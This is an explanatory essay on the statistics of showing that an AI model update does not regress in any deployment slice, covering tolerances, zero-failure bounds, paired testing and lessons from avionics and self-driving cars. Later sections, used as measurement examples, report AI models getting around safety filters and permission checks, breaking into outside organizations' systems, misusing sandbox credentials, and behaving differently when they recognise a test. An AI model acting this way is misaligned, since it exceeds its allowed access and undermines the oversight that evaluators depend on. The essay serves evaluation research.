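# Statistical Limits on Certifying That an AI System Has Not Regressed in Any Deployment Slice

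## What it means to say that no slice got worse

Companies that run AI systems update them often. They retrain a model on newer data, adapt it to a new task or compress it so that it costs less to run, and sometimes a supplier swaps the model behind a service without telling them. Each time, someone has to decide whether the new version may replace the old one, often based on the average score on a set of test questions. That average can rise while the system gets worse at something specific, such as one language or one kind of task. Software engineers call such a loss a regression, which is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name. The question is whether a finite amount of testing can show that an update has caused no regressions.

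Some names make the question easier to handle. The incumbent is the version now in use, and the candidate is the updated version that someone proposes to release. A slice is a defined part of the system's use, such as a language, a task, a customer group or a type of request. A regression in a slice means that the candidate's expected performance there is worse than the incumbent's. The figures in this table are invented:

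| Slice | Share of requests | Incumbent, % correct | Candidate, % correct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 70% | 90.0 | 93.0 | +3.0 |
| Programming | 20% | 85.0 | 88.0 | +3.0 |
| Swahili questions | 10% | 80.0 | 74.0 | −6.0 |
| All requests | 100% | 88.0 | 90.1 | +2.1 |

Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would release the candidate. Swahili speakers lose six points, but they send only a tenth of the requests, so their loss lowers the average by 0.6 points, and gains elsewhere more than offset it. A smaller slice could get much worse with little effect on the average. If Swahili made up 1% of requests, its score could drop from 80% to zero and lower the average by only 0.8 points.

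Real updates show the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update of ChatGPT, records that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts and scored 54.0 on a test of clinical questions, up from 38.4. But in simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% for the latest version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad responses when it tried the model on live users, and wrote that it would investigate the disparity. The score on prompts about extremism also fell, from 0.943 to 0.906, but OpenAI classed the two results as comparable because the difference was not statistically significant.

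### The claim in symbols

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, write the claim in a form that removes most of the ambiguity. The developer first fixes a list of slices. For each slice $s$, let $q_s$ be the score that a model can expect on a request drawn at random from that slice, with higher scores better. The quantity of interest is the difference

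$$D_s = q_s(\text{candidate}) - q_s(\text{incumbent}),$$

and the claim that no slice got worse becomes

$$D_s \ge -\varepsilon_s \quad \text{for every slice } s.$$

Here $\varepsilon_s$ is the tolerance, the largest decline that still counts as no regression. Statisticians call it the margin. The developer has to set it before seeing the test results, since otherwise they could choose one large enough to allow whatever decline they found. With a tolerance of one percentage point in every slice, the candidate in the table fails because its $D_s$ for Swahili is −0.06, below the minimum of −0.01.

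$D_s$ is an expected value, which means an average over all the requests that the slice would produce. Nobody observes it directly, because almost none of those requests will ever be tested. A tester can estimate it by running both versions on the same sample of requests, subtracting the incumbent's score from the candidate's on each one, and averaging the differences.

The claim allows a small decline because a tolerance of zero would put a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent on the border between passing and failing. No finite amount of data can distinguish such a candidate from one that is very slightly worse. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) also uses a tolerance, so its verdict "safe" means that the decline is smaller than the tolerance, not that there is no decline. If every slice declines by slightly less than its tolerance, the candidate satisfies the claim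 even though it is worse than the incumbent everywhere. Zhang and colleagues point this out and suggest that a developer who also cares about the average should test it as a separate requirement.

### Three readings of "never"

A developer who promises that an update never regresses might mean any of three things.

On the strictest reading, no single input gets worse. An input that the incumbent handled correctly and the candidate gets wrong is a negative flip, and Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, measure regression as the share of test inputs that flip in this way. Where answers are simply right or wrong, the link with $D_s$ is short:

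$$D_s = (\text{share newly right}) - (\text{share newly wrong}).$$

A slice in which 3% of requests change from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong therefore has the same average as before, and $D_s = 0$. One negative flip in a sample is enough to refute the strict promise, and flips are common enough that Xie and colleagues found them after changing only the random seed used in training. No finite sample can establish the promise, because a slice like "medical questions in Swahili" has unlimited possible inputs, and any untested one could be a negative flip. A sample can at most put an upper limit on how common these flips are.

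A weaker promise is that no slice's average falls by more than its tolerance, or $D_s \ge -\varepsilon_s$ for every slice $s$. This claim is true or false of a given candidate regardless of what anyone tests. A finite sample cannot prove it, because the sampled requests could be unrepresentative by chance, but if the tolerance is above zero, a sample can support it at a stated level of confidence.

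The remaining reading moves the promise from the candidate to the procedure that decides on its release. Write $\hat\theta$ for whichever version ends up in service: the candidate if it passes, the incumbent if it does not. The developer then promises that

$$P\big(\text{some slice has } D_s(\hat\theta) < -\varepsilon_s\big) \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number such as 5%. The event inside the brackets is a false release, the release of a candidate that is worse than the tolerance allows in at least one slice. A finite sample can support this promise in full, given some assumptions about how testers draw the requests, because it describes how often a method errs over many uses and the developer chooses the method.

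A developer can also keep a promise about false releases by never releasing anything, which makes the false-release rate zero but is useless. How useful a procedure is to its user depends on its power, the probability that a candidate that is good enough passes the test. Much of the disagreement over certification is about how much power remains when the limit on false releases is strict.

The claim that no slice got worse covers only the scores, slices and kinds of traffic that the developer wrote down. Zhang and colleagues exclude individual predictions, undiscovered slices, and later changes in what users ask.

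### The statistical vocabulary

The calculations assume a random sample, in which requests are drawn from a slice independently and in the proportions that users send them. Many safety tests deliberately use other kinds of samples. OpenAI built its tests of disallowed content around conversations that existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test is useful for finding regressions, but it does not directly estimate how often users will encounter them. Requests may also not be independent. Fifty questions about the same document carry less information than fifty questions about fifty documents, so a calculation that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty.

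A one-sided confidence bound turns a sample estimate into a limit. Suppose a tester runs both versions of the invented system on 400 Swahili requests. The candidate newly fails on 20 and newly succeeds on 12, so the estimated change is −8 in 400, or −2 points. The usual normal approximation puts the 95% lower bound at −4.3 points. Over many repetitions of the test, lower bounds calculated this way would fall below the true change about 95% of the time. So these 400 requests do not rule out a decline of four points. The matching upper bound is +0.3 points, so they do not rule out a slight improvement either. The tester could truthfully report "no statistically significant regression" even though the test failed to exclude a decline four times the one-point tolerance.

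When a test turns up no failures at all, the bound has a simple exact form. After $n$ requests without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at confidence $1-\alpha$ is

$$1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

For 100 clean requests at 95% confidence, this zero-failure bound is about 3%. It shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero. *RubricWorld* (2026), which describes a method for improving the instructions that language models follow when they grade answers, applies the formula in reverse. It marks a comparison as "unsupported" if the sample is too small to meet the required limit even with no failures.

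A developer can err by releasing a bad candidate or by holding back a good one. For a given test and amount of data, a stricter bar for release makes the first error rarer and the second more common. More data, or more informative data, can reduce both. An ordinary significance test for regressions limits false alarms about harmless updates but does not limit the release of bad candidates. A non-inferiority test, by contrast, passes a candidate only if the data rule out a decline larger than the tolerance.

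The difference is large when samples are small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a pilot that compared compressed models with their originals on 200 items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Neither of its two comparisons found a significant difference. Detecting one would have taken 4,923 items in one case and 17,347 in the other. The pilot had about 4% and 1% of the data required, so its failure to find a difference was almost uninformative. OpenAI's result on extremism is hard to interpret for a related reason. The table gives the scores but not the number of conversations behind them, so a reader cannot tell how large a decline the comparison would have missed.

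A prior is what one believes before the test, and a posterior is what one believes after updating on the result. A developer might test 1,000 candidates over the years, using a procedure that passes 5% of bad candidates (those worse than the tolerance allows) and 20% of good ones. If 900 of the candidates are bad, 45 bad ones and 20 good ones pass, so 69% of the released versions are bad. If only 100 are bad, 5 bad ones and 180 good ones pass, so under 3% of the released versions are bad. The procedure passes 5% of bad candidates in both cases. Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantee is "not a posterior probability for the observed model", and it does not limit the share of released updates that are bad. Estimating how likely a particular candidate is to be safe requires a prior, and people can disagree about priors.

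### Forty slices, one failure in ten thousand

To compare the answers, suppose a company runs an assistant with 40 slices, for example eight languages times five kinds of task. It wants to replace the incumbent with a candidate, and it has set a limit of one serious failure per 10,000 uses in each slice. A serious failure might be a dangerous dose in a medical answer or the deletion of a file the user wanted to keep.

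Score each use 1 if nothing serious goes wrong and 0 if something does. If the incumbent fails at rate $r_s$ in slice $s$ and the candidate at rate $p_s$, then $D_s = r_s - p_s$. The company requires $p_s \le 0.0001$ in all 40 slices. Where the incumbent almost never fails, this limit amounts to a tolerance of 0.0001. Where the incumbent fails once in 20,000 uses, its failure rate is already half the limit, so the tolerance is 0.00005. The example uses the limit on the candidate's own rate except when discussing a comparison with the incumbent.

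Suppose the company tests 1,000 random requests in each slice, 40,000 in all. A candidate whose failure rate is exactly at the limit in every slice would produce about four serious failures in total, and most slices would show none. A slice in which the candidate fails ten times as often as the limit allows would still show no serious failures 37% of the time.

People who have worked on the problem give the company conflicting advice. One view is that testing alone cannot show that no slice got worse, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Zhang and colleagues hold that the claim can be certified if the company fixes a tolerance in advance and keeps the incumbent whenever the evidence falls short. Balachandran argues that the way to make certification practical is sequential testing,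 in which the company checks the evidence as it comes in and stops as soon as there is enough. Advocates of partial pooling would estimate each slice partly from its own data and partly from the data of the other 39. Others would stop sampling evenly and test the requests on which the candidate is most likely to fail.

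## The view that testing alone cannot show it

The case against relying on tests starts from the best result a test can give, which is no failures at all. Suppose that in one slice the candidate's true rate of serious failures is $p$. If requests are independent, each goes well with probability $1-p$, and $n$ in a row go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. A company that wants a candidate at the limit to pass by luck no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the time therefore needs

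$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha, \quad\text{or}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

Solving for $p$ instead of $n$ gives the zero-failure bound. At 95% confidence there is a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is very nearly $-p$, so $n$ has to be about $3/p$. Read the other way, $n$ clean trials put the upper limit on the failure rate at about $3/n$. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

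In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a patient losing a limb or dying from an injured blood vessel. The upper limits on that risk ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest. They called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend such an operation based on a single series.

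For a limit of one serious failure in 10,000 uses, the company with the 40-slice assistant needs 29,956 requests without a serious failure in each slice, or about 1.2 million in all. Even with no serious failures, its 1,000 requests per slice would only put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times too high. The company does not have to tighten the 5% error rate because there are 40 slices. A bad candidate exceeds the limit in at least one slice, and it can be released only if it passes the test there, which happens at most 5% of the time.

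The testing burden comes from checking each slice separately. If all 1.2 million requests came back clean, the rule of three would put the average failure rate across the slices below about 1 in 400,000, but the rate in each slice only below 1 in 10,000. The company cannot recover the limit on the average by combining the 40 separate limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining rule-of-three figures gives a result more pessimistic than the 5% level of each one.

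### Passing all 40 slices

A test this strict rejects bad candidates, but also most good ones. The table assumes that the candidate has the same failure rate in every slice and that the company requires 29,956 clean requests in each.

| Candidate's failure rate | Passes one slice | Passes all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (at the limit) | 5% | practically never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 6 times in a million |
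| 1 in 1 million | 97% | 30% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.7% | 89% |

A candidate ten times safer than the limit has a decent chance of passing in any given slice but almost no chance of passing in all of them, because it will produce about 12 serious failures over 1.2 million requests, and one is enough to reject it. Even a candidate a hundred times safer than the limit is rejected more often than it passes.

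These figures belong to the zero-failure test, which is the smallest test that gives 95% confidence and also the least forgiving. A candidate at the limit would average three failures in 29,956 requests, so a single failure is mild evidence that a candidate is better than the limit, but the zero-failure test still rejects it. The company could instead allow up to four failures in each slice. To keep the 5% risk, it would then need about 91,500 requests per slice, or 3.7 million in all. A candidate ten times safer than the limit would pass in every slice about 90% of the time, so tripling the data would prevent most wrongful rejections of such a candidate. However, the company would typically have seen about 37 serious failures in testing before releasing that candidate, and it might find the decision hard to explain.

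### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers had this argument about aircraft long before it arose for language models. A common requirement for an airliner's critical systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less strict than it sounds, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure.

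Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer may conclude when a program has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate and describe the observer's prior by two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The probability that the program then runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a.$$

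For an observer who initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, this becomes $t_0/(t_0+t)$, which equals one half when $t = t_0$. A thousand clean hours therefore support only an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion more requires first observing a billion clean hours. Likewise, after 30,000 clean requests in a slice, the assistant has an even chance of another 30,000. If the slice receives a million requests a month, the chance of a month without a serious failure is about 3%.

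Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is "rather unrealistic", because real observers know something about how a program was written. They therefore also consider observers who already hold beliefs about the program. In one of their examples, the requirement is a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test has lasted a thousand hours. The observer reaches the required 50%, but only by having started at 46%, so the test added just four percentage points.

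They then looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found each candidate too weak. One candidate was the developer's track record, but if a method has produced ten successes in ten projects and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that the next project succeeds is 11 in 12, which is far too low. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini attribute the problem to "the paucity of evidence", which better statistics cannot fix.

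Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA by calculating how long the tests would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Observing a single failure would therefore take over a million years on average with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

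They also examined two ways to avoid the wait. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but for one experimental program the fitted trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the original problem.

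Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and a tester can run one every tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They set such systems aside because flight controls don't work this way. An AI assistant is closer to the exception, since a company can run many copies at once and replay months of requests in much less time. Its failure limit is also far less strict than one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 per use for safety-critical software.

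So a company could probably run its 1.2 million requests. Judging the answers is harder. At two minutes each, human reviewers would need 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years, for every candidate. An automatic grader is faster but makes mistakes. If it misses half of all serious failures, 29,956 apparently clean requests show only that the failure rate is below 2 in 10,000, rather than 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make the general point that cheap computing has allowed much longer simulated tests, and that it now matters more whether the test equipment and the method for deciding which outputs are correct can be trusted.

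In the same article they complain that supporters had credited them with fixed numerical limits. They had meant to show how much evidence a given claim needs, and wrote that "claiming that the same limits apply to all systems would be absurd". Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical software, but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

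### Miles without a death

The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. By the zero-failure calculation, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

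That assumes a perfect record, and it shows only that the cars are no worse than people. To show that they are better, Kalra and Paddock use

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the human death rate per mile, $\lambda_1$ is the lower rate that the cars really have, and the two $z$ values come from the normal distribution (1.645 for 95% confidence, 0.842 for 80% power). If the cars are 20% safer, showing it takes about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years with the same fleet. Accepting 50% power brings this down to 5 billion. The difference between the two rates enters squared, so small improvements are extremely expensive to show: an improvement of 5% needs 215 billion miles.

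Some of the assumptions behind these figures make the task look easier than it is. Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as exactly known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A company comparing two versions of an assistant has no known benchmark, because it must estimate the incumbent's rare failures as well as the candidate's. Other assumptions make the task look harder than it is. The fleet of 100 was larger than any Kalra and Paddock knew of in 2016, but a fleet could be larger still, and ordinary driving is a slow way to encounter dangerous situations.

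The conclusion also depends on what counts as a failure. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the failure-free distance drops to 3.9 million miles, or two months of driving. Kalra and Paddock add that a non-inferiority test might need fewer miles if people would accept cars slightly worse than human drivers and the cars were in fact better. They conclude only that developers cannot assess the cars by test-driving alone before release. They recommend simulation, tests of specific scenarios and pilot studies, but expect some uncertainty to remain.

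### Safety suites for language models

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the arithmetic to the collections of harmful requests that companies use to test language models. One of the most widely cited, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a test with AdvBench will find no harmful answers 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. If the model fails on one prompt in 10,000, AdvBench will find no harmful answers 95% of the time, and the number of prompts needed rises to 29,956, the same number that the company needs for a single slice.

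Kaur wrote the paper partly to argue against people who think the suites are worthless. For a harm rate of 1%, 299 clean prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites are bigger than that. A clean run on AdvBench supports the claim that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 174 such prompts. Kaur objects that companies report seeing no harmful outputs instead of stating the limit that the run supports.

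A clean run and a single harmful answer can also differ greatly in how much they tell a tester. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model fails at some rate $p$ and that it fails at only half that rate, and asks how far each result should shift belief between them. Take a tester who considers them equally likely, with $p$ at 1 in 1,000. A clean run on AdvBench lowers the probability of the worse hypothesis from 50% to about 44%. One harmful answer in the 520 raises it to about 61%. The two results carry equal weight when

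$$p \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},$$

where $r$ is the better rate divided by the worse one, here one half. For 520 prompts this crossing point is 1.33 failures per 1,000. Below it, one observed failure outweighs a clean result, and at 1 in 10,000 it carries about 26 times as much evidence. Above it, the clean result counts for more. The crossing point falls as the test grows, and with 29,956 requests it is about 2.3 per 100,000. That is below the company's limit, so a company that really ran a test of that size would learn more from a clean slice than from one with a single failure.

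These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but many prompts in real suites are variations on a smaller number of templates. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey sampling. If prompts come in groups of $m$ and answers within a group have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. Groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 give a factor of 3.4. With that factor, AdvBench would be equivalent to about 150 independent prompts, and the company would need roughly 102,000 requests per slice. Kaur describes the correction as a rough approximation.

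Kaur assumed the harm rates in the audit and applied the same rates to all eight suites. One suite contains multiple-choice questions, and another mainly checks whether models refuse harmless requests. The audit therefore shows what tests of these sizes could establish, not how often any particular model fails.

### Prior knowledge and better-aimed tests

The main reply to all these calculations is that they assume the tester knows nothing beforehand and draws requests at random. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, dispute the first assumption. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a dye that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new dye has such a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new dye's risk at 1.8%,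 which is 12 times the old dye's risk, though nobody had any reason to expect the new one to be so bad.

Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior whose average is the old dye's risk and which gives a 95% chance that the new dye's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 clean cases, that 95% limit falls to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. They also show that a tester who wants a "noninformative" prior, one meant to express no opinion, must still choose among several, which give limits from almost zero to 1.8% after the same 167 patients.

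Their prior for the new dye, applied to one slice of the assistant, would bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000 after about 2,000 clean requests instead of 29,956. But the prior is more optimistic than it looks, because it gives about an 80% chance, before any testing, that the failure rate is already below 1 in 10,000. Another prior from the same mathematical family, with the same average but less of its weight close to zero, gives only about a 6% chance, so the company would need about 29,300 clean requests. Two people could therefore agree on the expected failure rate and still disagree by a factor of 14 about how much testing is enough. A clean run of 2,000 requests would do little to show which of them was right, since both expected few failures.

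By relying on a prior, the company also gives up the guarantee that a bad candidate passes no more than 5% of the time. A candidate exactly at the limit gets through 2,000 requests without a failure 82% of the time, and the company may still believe that this candidate is probably safe. The reply is therefore strongest where the prior rests on a good record of closely similar systems and the decision calls for a best judgment. Conservative Bayesian inference, in which the tester specifies only part of a prior, is meant to make the result depend less on the prior's exact shape.

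The assumption of random testing is easier to challenge, and Kaur does so while defending the rest of the calculation. The strength of the evidence depends on how differently acceptable and dangerous models respond to the test. Kaur imagines a team of attackers whose campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed suite at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The percentages are invented. A real team would have to measure its success rate against dangerous models by attacking a model known to have the fault, and at least put an upper limit on its success rate against acceptable ones. Kaur found that AI laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

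## Why a safer system can be harder to certify

The zero-failure test evaluates only the candidate. A company that already has an assistant in service often wants to check instead that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, the version its users have now. That comparison can require more testing when the incumbent has a good safety record. If both versions fail once in 10,000 uses, it takes about 124,000 test requests per version in each slice to rule out that the candidate fails twice as often as the incumbent. If both fail once in a million uses, it takes 12.4 million, a hundred times as many.

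### Comparing two rare rates

Suppose both versions have the same true failure rate $p$, and the company tests each on $n$ requests. Each version then produces about $np$ failures. When failures are rare, the variance of that count is about equal to its average, so the variance of the estimated rate is about $p/n$. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2p/n}$.

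Write $\delta$ for the tolerance, which here is the largest acceptable rise in the failure rate. The candidate passes a non-inferiority test if the estimated rise is at least $z_\alpha$ standard errors below $\delta$. Chance also moves the estimate up and down, so a harmless candidate will pass with probability $1-\beta$ only if the tolerance leaves room for another $z_\beta$ standard errors:

$$\delta = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}, \quad\text{or}\quad n \approx (z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\frac{2p}{\delta^2}.$$

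For a 5% risk of passing a bad candidate and 80% power, $(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2$ is 6.18. Kalra and Paddock's formula for self-driving cars has the same form, but with a single rate in place of $2p$ because only the cars needed testing. A company that has to measure both versions needs twice as many requests for each version as it would if it had to measure only one, so it needs four times as many in total.

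To rule out a doubling, the company sets $\delta = p$, and the formula becomes $n \approx 12.4/p$. Each version therefore has to produce about 12 failures during the test, however rare failures are. A safer system needs a longer test because the information comes from failures, and it produces them more slowly. Ruling out a 50% increase takes about 50 failures per version, and ruling out a 10% increase takes about 1,240.

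The figure of 124,000 is also optimistic because it assumes that the company knows the incumbent's rate well enough to fix the tolerance at 0.0001 beforehand. If the company must estimate that rate from the same test, it has to test the ratio of two uncertain rates, and the number rises to about 260,000. With 80% power in each of the 40 slices, a harmless candidate would pass in all of them only about once in 7,500 attempts. To give it an 80% chance of passing everywhere, the company needs about 350,000 requests per version in each slice, or 28 million in all, even with the tolerance fixed beforehand.

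Some real failure rates are in this range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, describes cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic saw these in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored during internal use. Showing that the next version does such things less than twice as often as the current one would therefore take at least 124,000 completions per version, and more if the true rate is well below 0.01%.

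### Relative and absolute tolerances

When the goal is to rule out a doubling, the tolerance is relative to the incumbent's failure rate, so it shrinks as the incumbent improves. A company could instead choose a fixed absolute tolerance, such as one extra failure per 10,000 uses. Then $\delta$ stays the same while $p$ falls, and the formula gives a smaller required sample size.

| Failure rate of both versions | Requests per version to rule out a doubling | Requests per version to rule out one extra failure per 10,000 uses |
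|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 12,400 | 1.24 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 124,000 | 124,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.24 million | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | 12.4 million | 29,956 |

For the last two rows of the right-hand column, the formula would give 12,400 and 1,240 requests. Those numbers are too small, because even with no failures, tests of that length could not rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. The table gives the zero-failure minimum instead. The company does not have to test the incumbent in these two cases, since a candidate that fails less than once in 10,000 uses cannot have a failure rate more than 1 in 10,000 above any incumbent's.

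So the paradox holds for relative claims and reverses for absolute ones. A safer system clears a fixed bar more easily.

An absolute tolerance can let through a candidate that is much worse than the incumbent. If the incumbent fails once in a million uses, a tolerance of one extra failure per 10,000 allows a candidate that fails about a hundred times as often. In a slice with a million uses a month, serious failures would rise from one a month to about a hundred, and users would reasonably call that a regression. But a relative tolerance can require an enormous amount of testing to prevent very little harm. If both versions failed once in a billion uses, the same slice would go about 80 years between failures. Ruling out a doubling of the failure rate, which would shorten that to about 40 years, would take over 12 billion requests per version.

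A company can avoid both extremes by basing its tolerance on the harm it would accept. If it could tolerate ten extra serious failures a month in a slice with a million monthly uses, the tolerance is 1 in 100,000. For a system that fails once in a million uses, about 300,000 requests without a failure are enough. That is ten times as many requests as the looser absolute standard requires and about a fortieth of the number needed to rule out a doubling.

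The failure rate also depends on how widely the company draws the slice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 47,000. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, or about 1 in 120 million. Neither figure is the failure rate of any one model, because the transcripts come from several. Ruling out a doubling would take about 580,000 transcripts per version at the first rate and about 1.5 billion at the second. An absolute tolerance of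 1 in 10,000 would let a candidate add failures at either rate, although all four incidents involved break-ins at real organizations.

### A gap of 0.2 points

Small differences are hard to establish even when failures are fairly common. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported how often its models misbehave in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of scenarios at more than 1,800, so Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in roughly 56 of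 them and Opus 5.5 in roughly 59.

The improvement on Mythos 5 is beyond doubt, and a few dozen scenarios would have been enough to show it. The gap between the two newer models is a different matter. To find out how much data would confirm a true gap of that size, replace $2p$ in the formula with the sum of the two variances and let $\delta$ be the gap itself:

$$n \approx 6.18 \times \frac{0.031 \times 0.969 + 0.033 \times 0.967}{0.002^2} \approx 96{,}000.$$

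That is 96,000 independent scenarios per model, over fifty times the 1,800 in the test. If Mythos 5.2 really is better by 0.2 points, a test of that size would confirm it only about 10% of the time.

The same data can still limit how much worse Mythos 5.2 might be than Opus 5.5. With 1,800 independent scenarios per model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, and the one-sided 95% bound puts Mythos 5.2 at most 0.8 points worse. It would therefore pass a non-inferiority test with a tolerance of one percentage point and fail one with a tolerance of half a point. Developers seldom report small differences this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes its results on election integrity as slightly lower than those of its predecessor "but within the margin of error". Like OpenAI's description of its extremism results, this omits how large a decline the test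 could have missed.

Even 96,000 may be too few, because scenarios in such tests often resemble one another. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a separate Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and places something outside that would help them finish. Faisal reports that Siren's more than 1,700 scenarios are combinations built on 26 environments, or about 65 scenarios per environment. If results within an environment had a correlation of 0.1, the correction that Kaur uses would make those scenarios worth only about 230 independent ones. The 0.1 is an illustration, but interpreting a gap of a few tenths of a point requires knowing the real value.

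More scenarios would also not correct errors that push every result in the same direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a separate part of Anthropic's testing, an automated audit of the models' behavior. Investigators with access to the models' internal workings judged that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does. If it also made the model slightly more careful in the sandbox test, it could account for the whole 0.2 points, and a larger sample would only measure the misleading gap more precisely.

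### Running both versions on the same inputs

The calculations so far give each version its own random sample. A company can usually do better by running both versions on the same requests. A request that both handle well, or on which both fail, adds nothing to the difference between them. Only the requests on which they differ count, whether as negative flips or as new successes. If $d$ is the share of requests on which exactly one version fails, the required number becomes

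$$n \approx (z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\frac{d}{\delta^2},$$

which is the earlier formula with $d$ in place of $2p$.

Pairing reduces the number of questions needed more when the two versions share more failures. For ordinary mistakes the reduction can be large, since some questions are too hard for both. Suppose each version gets 30% of an exam wrong, and both miss the same 27%. Each version then fails alone on 3% of the questions, so $d$ is 6%. The variance per question is about 0.06 with pairing and 0.42 with two separate samples, so pairing cuts the required number of questions to a seventh.

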